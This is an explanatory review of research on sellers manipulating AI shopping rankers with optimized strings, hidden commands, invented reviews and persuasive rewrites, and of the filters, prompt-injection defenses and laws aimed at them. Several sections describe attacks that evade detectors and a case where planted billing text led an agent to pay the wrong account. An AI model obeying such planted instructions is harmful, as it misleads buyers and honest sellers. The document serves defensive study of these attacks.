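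They then calculated the residual gain, which is the normalized rank gain left after the filter replaces every flagged text with the original. The last column shows the residual gain if the shop flags every text that at least one of the two filters flags, at a combined false-positive rate of 10%.

| Method | Gain without a filter | Flagged by the judge | Gain left after the judge | Gain left after the word list | Gain left after either |
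|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank strings | 0.031 | 100% | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| RAF strings | 0.026 | 55% | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.003 |
| Tree search, Llama drafts | 0.179 | 60% | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| Tree search, Qwen drafts | 0.177 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| Style edits combined | 0.125 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Quotations | 0.105 | 76% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| Statistics | 0.090 | 74% | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
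| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Summary added in front | 0.079 | 18% | 0.075 | 0.048 | 0.046 |

The judge filter removes all of the gain from strings optimized with the model's weights. The combined rewrite keeps 0.108 of its 0.125 gain after the judge filter but only 0.015 after the word-list filter, because 74% of those rewrites contain a listed word. Added statistics lose most of their gain to the judge and little to the word list. Using both filters is clearly better than using either alone, although the tree search with Qwen's drafts still keeps almost half its gain after both.

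### Why a high separation score can hide a poor filter

Researchers often summarize a filter's performance with AUROC, the probability that a random manipulated text scores higher than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The GEO-BENCH judge gets 0.91 for the combined rewrite but still misses 69% of those texts when used as a filter.

A detector can have a high separation score and still miss every manipulated listing. Suppose a shop has 100 honest coffee-machine listings and 100 manipulated ones. Ninety of the honest listings are plain and score below all the manipulated ones, while the other ten are enthusiastic and score above them all. The separation score is 0.90. But if the shop is willing to flag at most six honest listings, it has to set the threshold among the scores of those ten, which is too high to catch any manipulated listing.

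Nimase and colleagues also calculated the separation score within each dataset and averaged the results, whereas a filter with one threshold has to work on all the datasets together. When they set a 5% threshold on four datasets and applied it to the fifth, the judge flagged 43% of the unaltered descriptions when the fifth was STSData and none when it was Ragroll. A shop that expands from coffee machines into books may therefore need to recalibrate its filter.

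Finally, a filter can catch ineffective texts and miss the ones that work. Most of the combined rewrites that the judge flagged had failed to promote the product. Combined rewrites moved 22% of targets into first place without a filter, and 21% of targets both reached first place and got past the judge.

### The question and the model both matter

A shop could also ask the ranker itself to report suspicious listings, as Bagga and colleagues did in their shopping tests. The table shows how often each ranker flagged six of their fourteen kinds of dishonest rewrite, with about 200 listings per kind.

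| Rewrite | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to rank it first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 77% |
| Hidden instructions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77% | 21% |
| Invented statistics | 98% | 100% | 97% | 63% | 60% |
| Hints that rivals disappoint | 35% | 87% | 87% | 55% | 52% |
| Success story | 13% | 81% | 38% | 53% | 60% |
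| Imitation of a style models prefer | 10% | 18% | 3% | 11% | 15% |

All five rankers detect direct commands fairly well, but their results differ on subtler texts. Llama was weak at detecting hidden instructions, which mattered because those rewrites raised products by an average of 3.4 places.

High flag rates are less impressive if the rankers also flag ordinary salesmanship. They flagged the authoritative style, the control in those tests, 33% to 56% of the time. Some of those flags may be reasonable, because the instructions for that style invite phrases such as guarantees.

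### Five persuasion devices

Yu and colleagues gave their judge a narrower question. SCI-Defense asks a language model to score each listing from 0 to 1 on five devices from research on persuasion and deception:

- Authority: piling up certificates, awards and expert endorsements.
- Social proof: claiming that everyone buys the product.
- Scarcity and urgency: pressing the buyer to act before stock or time runs out.
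- Comparative claims: running down named or implied rivals.
- Narrative purposiveness: leading the reader step by step to the conclusion that this is the one to buy.

The judge's instructions include an innocent example of each. One plainly stated safety certificate should score low, for instance, while a stack of endorsements should score high. The system then combines the five scores:

S = max(Σ w × s, b)

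where b = 0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65) if m is at least 0.65, and 0 otherwise

Here s is the score for each device, w is its weight (between 0.15 and 0.25), and m is the highest of the five scores. SCI-Defense flags a listing when S reaches 0.55. The invented review of the car-engine hose scored 0.9 for its narrative, 0.8 for its comparisons and 0 for the rest. Its weighted sum is 0.34, but b is 0.65, so the system flags it. b nearly always determines the result. The judge scores in steps of 0.1, so the system flags a listing when its strongest device reaches 0.8. The decision is easy to explain to a seller because a single device accounts for each of the judge's flags.

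Two other checks run alongside the judge and take less compute. One measures perplexity ten tokens at a time, and the other looks for listings stuffed with search terms, specifications and uses. The shop's ranker orders the products as usual, and the shop then moves any flagged product to the bottom.

At this setting, SCI-Defense detected 89.6% of the mock analyses and 96.2% of the invented reviews, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted a product into the top three, and the share of targets in the top three fell from 57% to 6.7%. Nearly all of the detection depended on the judge. Without it, the other two checks caught only 1% to 2% of the attacks.

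Shops can also paraphrase or shorten every listing before ranking, which blocks a similar share of these attacks but changes honest listings too.

These results are strong, but the test was favorable in some ways. GPT-4o mini wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the texts, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may more easily recognize text written by its own model family. GPT-4o, used as a second judge, agreed on 98.9% of the decisions, but it comes from the same family. When the researchers reworded the judge's instructions, only 72% of a sample of 180 texts received the same decision all five times. They also disclose that they dropped one component after seeing test results.

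The researchers also have a commercial interest. The paper lists TopCited.ai among the authors' affiliations and reports that the company already uses SCI-Defense.

### Text that wins without arguing

Yu and colleagues looked for texts that their filter would miss and found many. Using the same thresholds, they tested 120 examples of each type of appended text and 480 of each type of rewrite.

| Text | Detected | Improved the product's rank |
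|---|---|---|
| Appended: invented authorities | 100% | 19% |
| Appended: invented popularity | 100% | 21% |
| Appended: exaggerated specifications | 31% | 19% |
| Appended: gentle mix of devices | 26% | 22% |
| Appended: search terms | 25% | 37% |
| Appended: every conceivable use | 0.8% | 18% |
| Rewrite: quotations | 70% | 13% |
| Rewrite: citations | 13% | 13% |
| Rewrite: statistics | 2.7% | 14% |
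| Rewrite: authoritative tone | 2.1% | 13% |

A listing that recommends the Elm for students, offices, campers, restaurants and grandparents looks relevant to almost any request and contains no argument for the judge to detect. The relevance check was meant to catch such padding, but its threshold was set too conservatively to flag any of it.

By contrast, the GEO-BENCH judge caught 74% of the statistics. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two tests used different descriptions and GEO-BENCH allowed five times as many false positives. But the question given to each judge probably explains much of the gap. GEO-BENCH's question covers any attempt to influence a ranking, whereas SCI-Defense's covers five devices, which don't include invented numbers. The gap is even wider for StealthRank, where the GEO-BENCH judge flagged all of the texts and the SCI-Defense judge flagged none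 of the 1,776 that the StealthRank team had released.

The perplexity check in SCI-Defense caught 22% of the StealthRank texts. The researchers had set its threshold using data that contained no optimized strings, and a threshold suited to the catalogue could have caught more.

Detection is also weaker on web pages. SCI-Defense detected 97.5% of the mock analyses and all the invented reviews on Amazon listings, but only 50% of the analyses and 77% of the reviews on web pages. Arguments for an informational page sound less like a sales pitch and rarely attack a rival. The gap matters for assistants that read the open web as well as a shop's catalogue.

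SCI-Defense also missed most shortened attacks, blocking 25 of the 197 that got a product into the top three. A lower threshold would have blocked 88, but it would also have raised the share of honest texts flagged from 1.2% to about 2.5%.

### Most flags may fall on honest sellers

Even with a false-positive rate of 1.2%, SCI-Defense could flag more honest listings than manipulated ones, because a shop has far more honest listings. Suppose a shop has a million listings and 1% are manipulated. SCI-Defense detected 93% of the attacks overall, so it would flag about 9,300 of the 10,000 manipulated listings. It would also flag 1.2% of the 990,000 honest ones, or about 11,900.

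In general, the share of flags that are correct is

d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of listings that are manipulated.

| Listings that are manipulated | Manipulated listings flagged | Honest listings flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 930 | 12,000 | 7% |
| 1% | 9,300 | 11,900 | 44% |
| 5% | 46,500 | 11,400 | 80% |
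| 10% | 93,000 | 10,800 | 90% |

If 1% of listings are manipulated, a detector's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for nine in ten of its flags to be correct. In a set of one million listings, the 6% false-positive rate from the GEO-BENCH setting would flag 59,400 of the 990,000 honest ones.

A shop could have people check the flags. At five minutes each, the 21,200 flags in the 1% case would take one person most of a working year, which a large shop can afford. If the shop instead demotes flagged products automatically, the filter would wrongly demote at least one product in about 11% of lists of ten honest products, assuming the errors are independent.

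The calculation may slightly overstate the filter's false positives. Yu and colleagues counted every original listing and web page as honest, but a few of the 69 or so texts behind the 1.2% rate may really have been manipulative. Some of the false positives, however, come from the authority device, which they kept to catch invented endorsements. Removing it would have cut the rate to 0.5% without missing any more CORE attacks. Keeping it makes sellers with several genuine certificates more likely to be wrongly flagged, which raises a question of fairness as well as accuracy.

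### Sellers who adapt to the filter

All these detection rates would probably fall once sellers knew about the filter. In the 2023 work on perplexity, an attacker with the model's weights could almost always pass the basic filter by also optimizing for fluency, though the version that checks ten tokens at a time was harder to pass.

A seller can also learn from feedback which wording draws flags. When Bagga and colleagues optimized dishonest rewriting instructions to avoid flags, flag rates also fell with GPT-5 and Claude, even though the optimization had never queried either model. A shop therefore can't rely on keeping secret which model checks its listings.

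The tree search had no information about the GEO-BENCH judge, yet 78% of Qwen's drafts got past it, compared with 40% of Llama's. The judge was the same Qwen model that wrote those drafts, so it may have been less likely to flag text in its own style. That would be the opposite of what Yu and colleagues feared, and neither experiment settles the question. Nimase and colleagues also caution that inserted text can deceive an LLM judge, which, like the ranker, has to read the seller's words.

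To appeal a flag, an honest seller needs to know why the listing was flagged, but a dishonest seller can use that explanation to decide what to tone down.

Evading detection makes manipulated text less effective, though, since CORE's texts lost most of their effect once they were as short as an honest description. A filter that forces sellers to use weaker text does some good even if it never catches them.

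These filters can't catch a plain lie, however they are tuned. Yu and colleagues kept their judge from assessing whether claims are true, because it has no way to check them, and they call for a second system that compares claims with the catalogue. Until a shop has one, the Elm's seller can write that the machine heats up in 40 seconds when it takes four minutes, and the filters will miss it because the sentence is fluent, short and free of sales words, and doesn't argue for anything.

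## Making the shopping model harder to sway

Filtering requires deciding which listings are manipulative. A shop can avoid that decision by changing what its model reads about every product or how the model compares products. This can reduce the influence of text that no filter would flag, but it also affects honest listings.

### Rewriting or shortening every listing

Yu and colleagues compared two such treatments with their own filter, SCI-Defense. In one, a language model paraphrased every description in neutral language before the ranking. In the other, software cut every description to 500 characters. They used 120 Amazon searches and 240 manipulative texts, which were either mock analyses or invented reviews. Of these texts, 105 had lifted a product into the top three.

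| | Paraphrase every listing | Cut every listing | Demote flagged listings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks blocked | 98 of 105 | 104 of 105 | 104 of 105 |
| Attacked products still in the top three | 7.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Honest products pushed out of the top three | 4.0% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Average change in an honest product's rank | 0.68 places | 0.82 places | 0.14 places |
| Extra model calls per ranking | 10 | 0 | 10 |

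Paraphrasing pushed 4.0% of all 1,078 honest products out of the top three, and shortening pushed out 4.5%. At most 360 of the 1,078 could have been in the top three to begin with, so the share of top-three honest products that lost their places was at least 12% with paraphrasing and at least 13% with shortening. Some of them may not have deserved those places, since the original ranking also depended on wording.

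Shortening gets a near-perfect result because CORE, the attack that produced these texts, adds its passage after the original description, so a cut at 500 characters usually removes most or all of it. If a seller put the pitch first, the cut would remove the specifications instead. Paraphrasing doesn't have this weakness, but even a neutral paraphrase would repeat a false heating time.

Paraphrasing and shortening also block some text that the filter misses. Of the simple rewrites that Yu and colleagues had classed as fabricating or inflating, 51 reached the top three. Paraphrasing blocked 35 of these, shortening 30, and the filter 10. But paraphrasing also pushed out 30 of the 44 products that had reached the top three through a legitimate change of style, while shortening pushed out 25 and the filter none. Buyers aren't harmed when a product loses an advantage that came only from smoother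 prose, but some of these style changes may have made a real feature easier for the model to find by using simpler language.

### Separating data from instructions

To keep a model from obeying planted commands, a shop can use spotlighting, which means putting markers around outside text and telling the model never to follow instructions between them. It can also put a reminder in front of each piece of outside text. Developers can train the model on examples where the outside text contains a command and the correct answer doesn't follow it. Other defenses limit the agent's actions, for instance by blocking a payment to an account the user never mentioned.

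In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defenses against planted text, nine of them in a simulated shopping environment. They first planted a fixed command, then had a language model revise the planted text over six rounds, telling it only how often the attack had succeeded. The table shows seven of the conditions with GPT-4o mini as the agent, based on 20 ordinary tasks and 180 attacks.

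| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed command succeeded | Revised text succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 28.9% | 40.6% |
| Reminder before outside text | 25% | 15.0% | 24.4% |
| Markers around outside text | 25% | 27.8% | 36.1% |
| PIGuard: deletes suspicious sentences | 40% | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| DataFilter: a model deletes planted instructions | 20% | 7.8% | 10.6% |
| DRIFT: checks each action against a plan | 10% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
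| ROPE: checks where sensitive values came from | 35% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Markers hardly helped. The reminder worked better, but it made almost no difference when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the agent. PIGuard appeared to work perfectly until the attacker could revise the text, so testing with one fixed command can greatly overstate how well a shop is protected.

There are only 20 ordinary tasks, so the gap between 35% and 25% is just two tasks. DRIFT's drop from seven completed tasks to two is more worrying. ROPE has the best balance in this table, but the agent completes only seven tasks even without a defense, so it is a poor stand-in for a commercial one.

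Some models resisted well without any added defense. In a separate set of banking, workplace-chat and travel tasks, the revised texts succeeded 52.4% of the time with GPT-4o mini, 8.7% with GPT-5.4 mini and 1.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Better training against embedded commands could explain these results, but the experiment didn't isolate its effect from other differences between the models.

Attacks also tended to succeed more often when the user's request depended more on outside text. In the shopping environment, no more than 15.3% of attacks succeeded when the user had specified the whole task, whatever the defense. The rate reached 77.8% when the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions it found in some outside text, though that figure comes from a single task and nine attacks. A request to buy a good coffee machine falls between the two, because the user specifies the action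 but the agent has to choose the product based on the listings.

That is also why these defenses can't stop text that merely persuades. If a seller plants a new delivery address, ROPE can block it, because the address should come from the user. But the name of the coffee machine has to come from a listing, so checking where it came from can't show whether the agent chose the Elm for its features or because of the sales talk. Markers have the same limit, because a best-seller claim between them is still information about the Elm, which the model should use.

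Ma and colleagues describe a case in which even an attack on a payment needed no explicit command. The planted text read like ordinary billing details, PIGuard let it through, and the agent paid the wrong account.

### Warning the model

A shop can also warn its model about persuasion. Tang and colleagues, who built the shopping tasks with one right answer, told GPT-4o in its system prompt to guard against bias and put quality first. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy GPT-4o lost when a weaker product carried each cue.

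| Cue on a weaker product | Loss without the warning | Loss with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Command to choose it | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| Claim of large sales | 19.5 | 8.5 |
| Invented prestigious brand | 8.5 | 4.5 |

The warning removed most of the command's effect and roughly half the effect of the two claims. The result for the command is uncertain because the same paper reports a loss of 8.5 points for that command in its main results.

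A warning had a much weaker effect in Wang's experiments on tool choice. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the tool with the sales-heavy description 12 percentage points less often, and the other four models showed no clear change. The wording may explain part of the difference, since Wang warned the models that some tools were commercial partners but didn't tell them how to treat praise.

A "Sponsored" label did more than the general warning. It cut the sales-heavy tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points with four of the five models, though most of them still chose that tool more often than its rival. These exploratory tests covered the three consumer categories where earlier effects had been strongest. A shop can use such a label only when it knows a seller has paid for placement, so the label wouldn't help against an unpaid listing full of praise.

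Broad warnings could also make a model overcorrect. Filandrianos and colleagues conclude that persuasive cues are hard to counter because their effects are unpredictable. A model that learned to mark products down for every such cue might correct for popularity claims but further disadvantage products with low-stock notices, which already make a recommendation less likely.

### Reasoning and training against persuasion

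Longer reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. Tang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-14B with a model of similar size trained to reason step by step. When a weaker product's text included a command, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 8.5%, and the reasoning model's fell from 91.0% to 45.0%. When the text instead claimed large sales, both models ended at 66.5%, although the reasoning model had started five points higher. Reasoning seems to help a model resist crude commands more than plausible claims.

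The same researchers tried training models to resist persuasive cues, but in recruitment rather than shopping. They fine-tuned the two models on 50 examples with written explanations of why the cue shouldn't matter, then tested them on 150 others. When a weaker candidate had an invented endorsement, training raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 68.0% to 76.0%. Without the endorsement, accuracy rose almost as much, from 71.3% to 78.0%, so most of the gain came from judging candidates better in general.

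An endorsement lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 12.7 points before training and 5.3 after. Training didn't help with irrelevant remarks, which lowered accuracy by 13.3 points before training and 16.7 after. The training examples argued explicitly against the planted cues, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model trained this way would resist a kind of persuasion it hadn't seen.

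### Averaging over different orders

Position bias needs a different remedy. A shop can run the ranker several times with the products in different orders and average the results:

average rank = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K

Here r₁ to r_K are a product's ranks in K runs. With ten products, ten rotations of the list put each product in every position exactly once, so a fixed bonus for coming first cancels out. This requires running the model ten times instead of once.

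Averaging recommendations over different prompt orders mainly protects sellers from an unlucky position in the prompt. *Ranked by Position* (2026) tested film recommendations and found that moving an irrelevant film to a better position raised its rank by 1.86 places on average, while a simple edit to its text raised it by 0.33. The two effects hardly interacted, so averaging could remove the effect of position and leave the effect of the edit almost unchanged.

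It would help more against text that works only when products are listed in certain orders, especially if the shop used the median rank. But sellers can respond by optimizing their text over many orders.

Two other approaches need only one run per ranking:

- Developers can train the model to give the same ranking when the order changes. The rankings it then gives for different orders can be compared using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when they are identical. In *Ranked by Position*, it was 0.98 for films, 0.93 for Amazon fashion and 0.91 for Amazon books.
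- They can change how the model processes the list. InvariRank, the method in *One Pass, Any Order* (2026), restricts which parts of the prompt can influence one another and puts the candidates in a shared position scheme. With two small open models, its rankings of films and books barely changed with the order, and their quality remained competitive.

Both require access to the model's internals, so a shop that rents a closed model would have to rely on averaging. Shuffling the list once for each request gives every seller the same chance of coming first, but Tang and colleagues found in the *Toolflation* markets that it doesn't help buyers choose between near-identical descriptions.

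### Comparing fixed attributes

A shop could have its model compare price, capacity and warranty before it considers any sales copy. Wang tested a related idea by moving each tool's capabilities and limits out of the prose and into separate fields. In each pair, the weaker tool was the one praised. The table covers the tasks where the weaker tool's numerical limit was too low, such as a maximum of three email recipients when the user needed 120.

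| What GPT-5.4 nano read | Chose the tool that could do the job |
|---|---|
| Prose with praise | 49% |
| Fields with praise beside them | 75% |
| Fields without praise | 88% |
| Prose without praise | 84% |

The last two rows are close, so the model could compare limits written in prose well enough when the text contained no praise. The fields helped mostly by weakening the effect of the praise. They also made the model depend less on the order of the tools. GPT-5.4 mini gained nothing from the fields alone, but about 13 points from removing the sales text. Wang chose this breakdown after seeing the data, and it covers only four kinds of task for the smaller model.

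The experiment changed the listings, so it doesn't show whether asking a model to compare attributes first would work. It may not, since telling shopping agents to ignore position made no significant difference in the mock store. A safer design would withhold the sales copy until the model has compared the fields, but this would disadvantage products whose best qualities don't fit into a field, such as how the coffee tastes.

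### Showing the platform's own records

The Elm's seller can put a false heating time in a field as easily as in a sentence. However, the platform has its own records of some attributes, such as the price it charged and how many buyers returned the machine, and it could show these beside the seller's claims.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analyzed verifiable claims in 1981. Suppose five coffee machines have return rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. Each seller can prove its machine's rate or stay silent, but can't lie about it.

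1. If everyone stays silent, buyers expect the average of 6%. The sellers with rates of 2% and 4% gain by disclosing them.
2. Buyers now expect 8% from the silent sellers, so the seller with a rate of 6% discloses too.
3. That leaves an average of 9%, and the seller with a rate of 8% discloses.
4. Only the worst machine remains, and its seller's silence reveals the rate of 10%.

The opposite happens with claims that nobody can check, because every seller can copy them until they mean nothing. But the argument holds only if proof is cheap, buyers know that sellers have the figure, and buyers treat a missing figure as a bad sign. A language model might overlook a missing return rate. The platform can avoid that problem by publishing the figure for every product, whether or not the seller wants it to.

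*Toolflation* proposes this for tool marketplaces, which can observe what each tool returns and show the record next to its description. Neither *Toolflation* nor Wang tested it. Wang's fields contained accurate limits, but no platform checked them, and no seller could enter a false one.

Verified figures would probably help some models more than others, since differing star ratings protected GPT-5 and o3 from promotional sentences better than they protected GPT-4o. A direct test would give a model the same exaggerated listings with and without the platform's records and measure how often it picks the product that best meets the buyer's needs. The test should also include new products, because a product that nobody has bought has no return rate.

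## What the findings mean for fair competition among sellers

If the Elm climbs from tenth place to first, the nine coffee machines above it each drop one place, but some lose more than others. Yu and colleagues note that the top few positions get almost all the attention. The machine that was first loses its lead and the one that was third drops out of the top three, while a machine that falls from sixth to seventh loses very little. The sellers who lose most are therefore the ones whose products the model would otherwise have recommended.

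### Who gains and who loses

The buyer's loss depends on what the Elm replaces in the cart. The amounts in this table are invented.

| What the buyer gets instead of the best choice | Buyer's loss | Rival's loss |
|---|---|---|
| An identical machine at the same price | Nothing | One sale |
| An identical machine that costs $15 more | $15 | One sale |
| A machine that doesn't meet the request | Up to the full price, or the trouble of a return | One sale |

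Text can therefore be unfair to a rival without costing the buyer anything. Experiments that measure only ranks can't show which row applies.

Kumar and Lakkaraju inferred that buyers were harmed because a $199 machine reached first place when the shopper wanted something affordable. They expected the objection that few people would buy such an expensive machine even if it ranked first, so they also promoted an $89 one. But the model usually ranked that machine second without the promotion, so a buyer who chose it might have lost little. Promoting the $199 machine would hurt buyers more, but they could also reject that machine more easily.

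Other experiments measured losses more directly:

| Group | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The seller who optimizes | A higher rank when it acts alone, and almost no average gain when all ten sellers make the same edit | Extra profit in a real shop |
| Sellers with better products | In the tool markets, the best tool lost at least ten percentage points of its share in seven of ten combinations | Lost sales of consumer goods |
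| Buyers | GPT-4o chose the right product 86% of the time, and 66.5% when a weaker one claimed large sales | Money lost by real shoppers |
| Platforms | – | Lost trust and advertising income |

The buyers in the third row were simulated. Manic counted fake-deal purchases, which are closer to real harm, but its test had no baseline.

With a 10% commission, a shop would earn $19.90 from the Elm and $3.50 from the Alder, so in the short run it profits when the Elm's text sways the recommendation. In the long run, it loses customers who no longer trust its advice. Shops don't always act on what their own technology could find. Weaver (2026) reports in *Study accuses Amazon, Walmart of deceiving shoppers* that a July 2026 study found that AI shopping assistants can often spot false "Made in USA" labels, but that Amazon and Walmart weren't using the assistants to crack down on the listings.

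Large shops also sell visibility as advertising. A seller who can reach first place with free text has less reason to buy an ad, so the shop has a commercial motive to police such text, but that doesn't make it impartial. In August, 22 states joined the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in suing Amazon, and the FTC (2026) alleges that the company secretly inflated prices in its search-ad auctions. If that is true, sellers have been overpaying for legitimate visibility, which makes manipulation more tempting.

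### Whether the same text helps small sellers

Kumar and Lakkaraju warn that optimized text gives a seller a considerable advantage and could disrupt fair competition. But they call a shop's use of such text more benign than other attacks on language models, and ask for research on its ethical limits and guidelines for responsible use.

Jin and colleagues, who developed CORE, see a problem in the rankings that exist without it. Their argument has three steps:

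1. Language models mostly keep the order in which a search engine returns products.
2. That order can bury small businesses and independent creators.
3. Text that overrides the order can make their products visible again.

Their experiments support only the first step. Their dataset records each product's price, rating and number of reviews, but not the seller's size. They promoted whichever product came last in the search results, which could be a multinational's. In the paper's opening example, a shopper wants a good camera and CORE lifts a Hello Kitty camera from last place to first. Hello Kitty is a world-famous brand, and nothing in the example suggests that its camera is the best.

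CORE also can't help a product that the search didn't retrieve. If the search returns ten products, CORE can promote the tenth but not the eleventh, and a very obscure seller is more likely to rank eleventh or lower. The search order may also be fair. A small seller with a better coffee machine can reasonably object to an order that reflects advertising budgets, but if the order reflects how well each machine fits the request, overriding it gives the buyer a worse match.

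Even if the third step is right, the benefit may not last. CORE needs only queries to a model, so large sellers can use it too. Jin and colleagues' model of position bias can show what would happen next. Suppose ten machines have equally appealing descriptions, the position bias has the paper's illustrative strength of 0.3, and the tool adds 2.7 to the appeal of any description, just enough to cancel the difference between first and tenth place in the prompt. If the ten machines' chances of ranking first must add up to 100%, they work out as follows:

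| Who uses the tool | First-listed machine's chance | Tenth-listed machine's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 27% | 1.8% |
| Only the tenth-listed seller | 22% | 22% |
| The first- and tenth-listed sellers | 81% | 5.4% |
| Only the first-listed seller | 85% | 0.4% |
| All ten sellers | 27% | 1.8% |

The tenth seller does very well until the leader buys the same tool. After that, it has to keep using the tool mainly to defend itself, because stopping would cut its chance of being recommended from 5.4% to 0.4%. When all ten sellers use the tool, the tenth is back where it started but is now also paying for the tool.

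This calculation assumes that the tool works equally well for everyone. Large sellers may benefit more because they can test their text on more customers. The test in the earlier ChatGPT example needs about 290 answers for each version of a description. That would take less than a day for a machine that is a candidate in 1,000 answers a day, but about two months for one that is a candidate in ten.

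Requiring sellers to be truthful wouldn't remove the large sellers' advantage. GPT-4o accepted a far higher price for a product described as a number-one best seller with over 100,000 customers than for one described as having over 1,000. Only a large seller can truthfully make the first claim, so a new company couldn't honestly match it even if its product were excellent.

The small-seller argument supports changing the ranker more than it supports using CORE. If a shop averages its rankings over several product orders, a product listed tenth in the prompt is no longer ranked lower because of its position, and its seller doesn't have to invent a customer or buy a tool.

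### A line between fair and unfair text

Four tests seem relevant to whether text is fair: whether it is true, whether shoppers can see it, whether it informs or only steers, and whether it describes the seller's product or attacks a rival's. The table applies these tests to four additions to the Elm's listing.

| Addition | True? | Visible? | Informative? | Attacks a rival? | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
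| The Elm heats up in 40 seconds (it does) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A hidden instruction telling the AI to rank the Elm first | Neither true nor false | No | No | No | No |
| A review by an invented customer whose Cedar leaked | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nine out of ten buyers keep the Elm (they do) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the wording also steers | No | Yes |

None of the tests is enough alone. A ban on false statements wouldn't cover the hidden instruction, because a command can't be false. A ban on hidden text wouldn't cover the fake review, and would prohibit the structured data that websites legitimately provide for search engines. A ban on mentioning rivals would stop the Elm's seller from pointing out that the Cedar takes three minutes longer to heat up, which a buyer may want to know.

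It works better to combine two rules, so that a listing is unfair if it makes a false or misleading claim, or if it contains text that is meant to influence the model but gives the shopper no information. The second rule covers commands to the model and gibberish optimized to sway it. It allows structured data as long as the data repeats facts that shoppers can also find on the page.

Under these rules, an attack on a rival is a reason for a heavier penalty but not a separate offense. The invented leak takes sales from the Cedar specifically, and it appears on a page that the Cedar's maker can't edit and may never read. The invented review of the car-engine hose did the same to a named competitor.

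The hardest cases are texts that are true but still sway a model's recommendation, such as those giving the share of buyers who keep a product instead of the share who return it. Punishing sellers for this would be excessive, since they have always chosen the more flattering version. The shop can solve the problem by showing every product's return rate in the same format.

Descriptions that list every conceivable use are also hard to regulate. Each use may be possible, and the list gives shoppers a little information. Such lists sometimes raise a product's rank, so allowing them can be unfair to other sellers. But a rule strict enough to ban them could also penalize honest sellers who describe several real uses. Limiting the length of the description field would be safer.

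The two rules are hard to enforce because filters can't check facts, and because a seller's purpose is hard to prove when a sentence could be aimed at both the model and the shopper.

### What the law covers in late 2026

Consumer law already covers most of the false text in these experiments, because false text usually deceives shoppers as well as models. It is less clear how the law treats text that only a model reads.

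In the United States, Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The FTC has long considered a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. An FTC rule in force since October 2024 also bans reviews and testimonials from people who don't exist or never used the product, including those written by AI. The rule would clearly cover the invented Cedar owner's testimonial. The Cedar's maker could also sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law that covers false advertising by competitors.

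The FTC is enforcing the rules on deception. In November 2026, the online retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims that included suppressing negative reviews, Newsroom America reported. But that case, like most of the law, concerns what shoppers could see. A hidden command to a shopping agent deceives the shopper only indirectly, through the agent's answer.

The main law in the European Union is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices and lists fake consumer reviews among those that are always unfair. It applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, even from outside, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on November 11. The proposal would replace the directive with a regulation that keeps its substance and applies directly in all member states.

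The proposal would also ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the ban would cover every trader with an online interface, and the Commission could blacklist specific designs without new legislation. For some widespread violations, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The ban would presumably cover a seller with its own website, but it might not cover one who only fills in a description box on someone else's marketplace, since the marketplace designs and runs the interface.

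None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have not yet taken positions. It is also uncertain how well the proposal would protect people who shop through AI agents, and *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves that question for later analysis. The legal scholar Christoph Busch had warned in August 2025 that the EU's reform plans paid little attention to agents that make purchases (summarized in MLex, *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says*, 2025).

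The United Kingdom has the most specific official guidance of the three on AI agents and consumer law, though it addresses a different problem. Its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act bans misleading practices and fake reviews. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the act's consumer rules took effect in April 2025, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the act, writes in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that recent cases depended on how a practice affects consumers' decisions, not on how new the technology is. The CMA has acted against websites that made false claims of urgency.

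The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that businesses are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company supplied it. If the Elm's seller lets an agent write its listing and the agent invents a heating time, the seller is responsible for that claim. The guidance also recommends regular human review of marketing that AI writes, which many seller agents in the market experiments did not have.

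The guidance also gives the example of a deal-comparison service that uses an agent to find the cheapest matching offers. The results should match the customer's criteria, and the service should explain how it ranks them and disclose any links with suppliers. If the agent keeps including deals that don't match, the business should fix its prompts or procedures. So if a hidden command makes such a service recommend the Elm to someone who wants a cheap machine, the service should fix its agent. Neither CMA document discusses what the Elm's seller owes anyone for writing the command.

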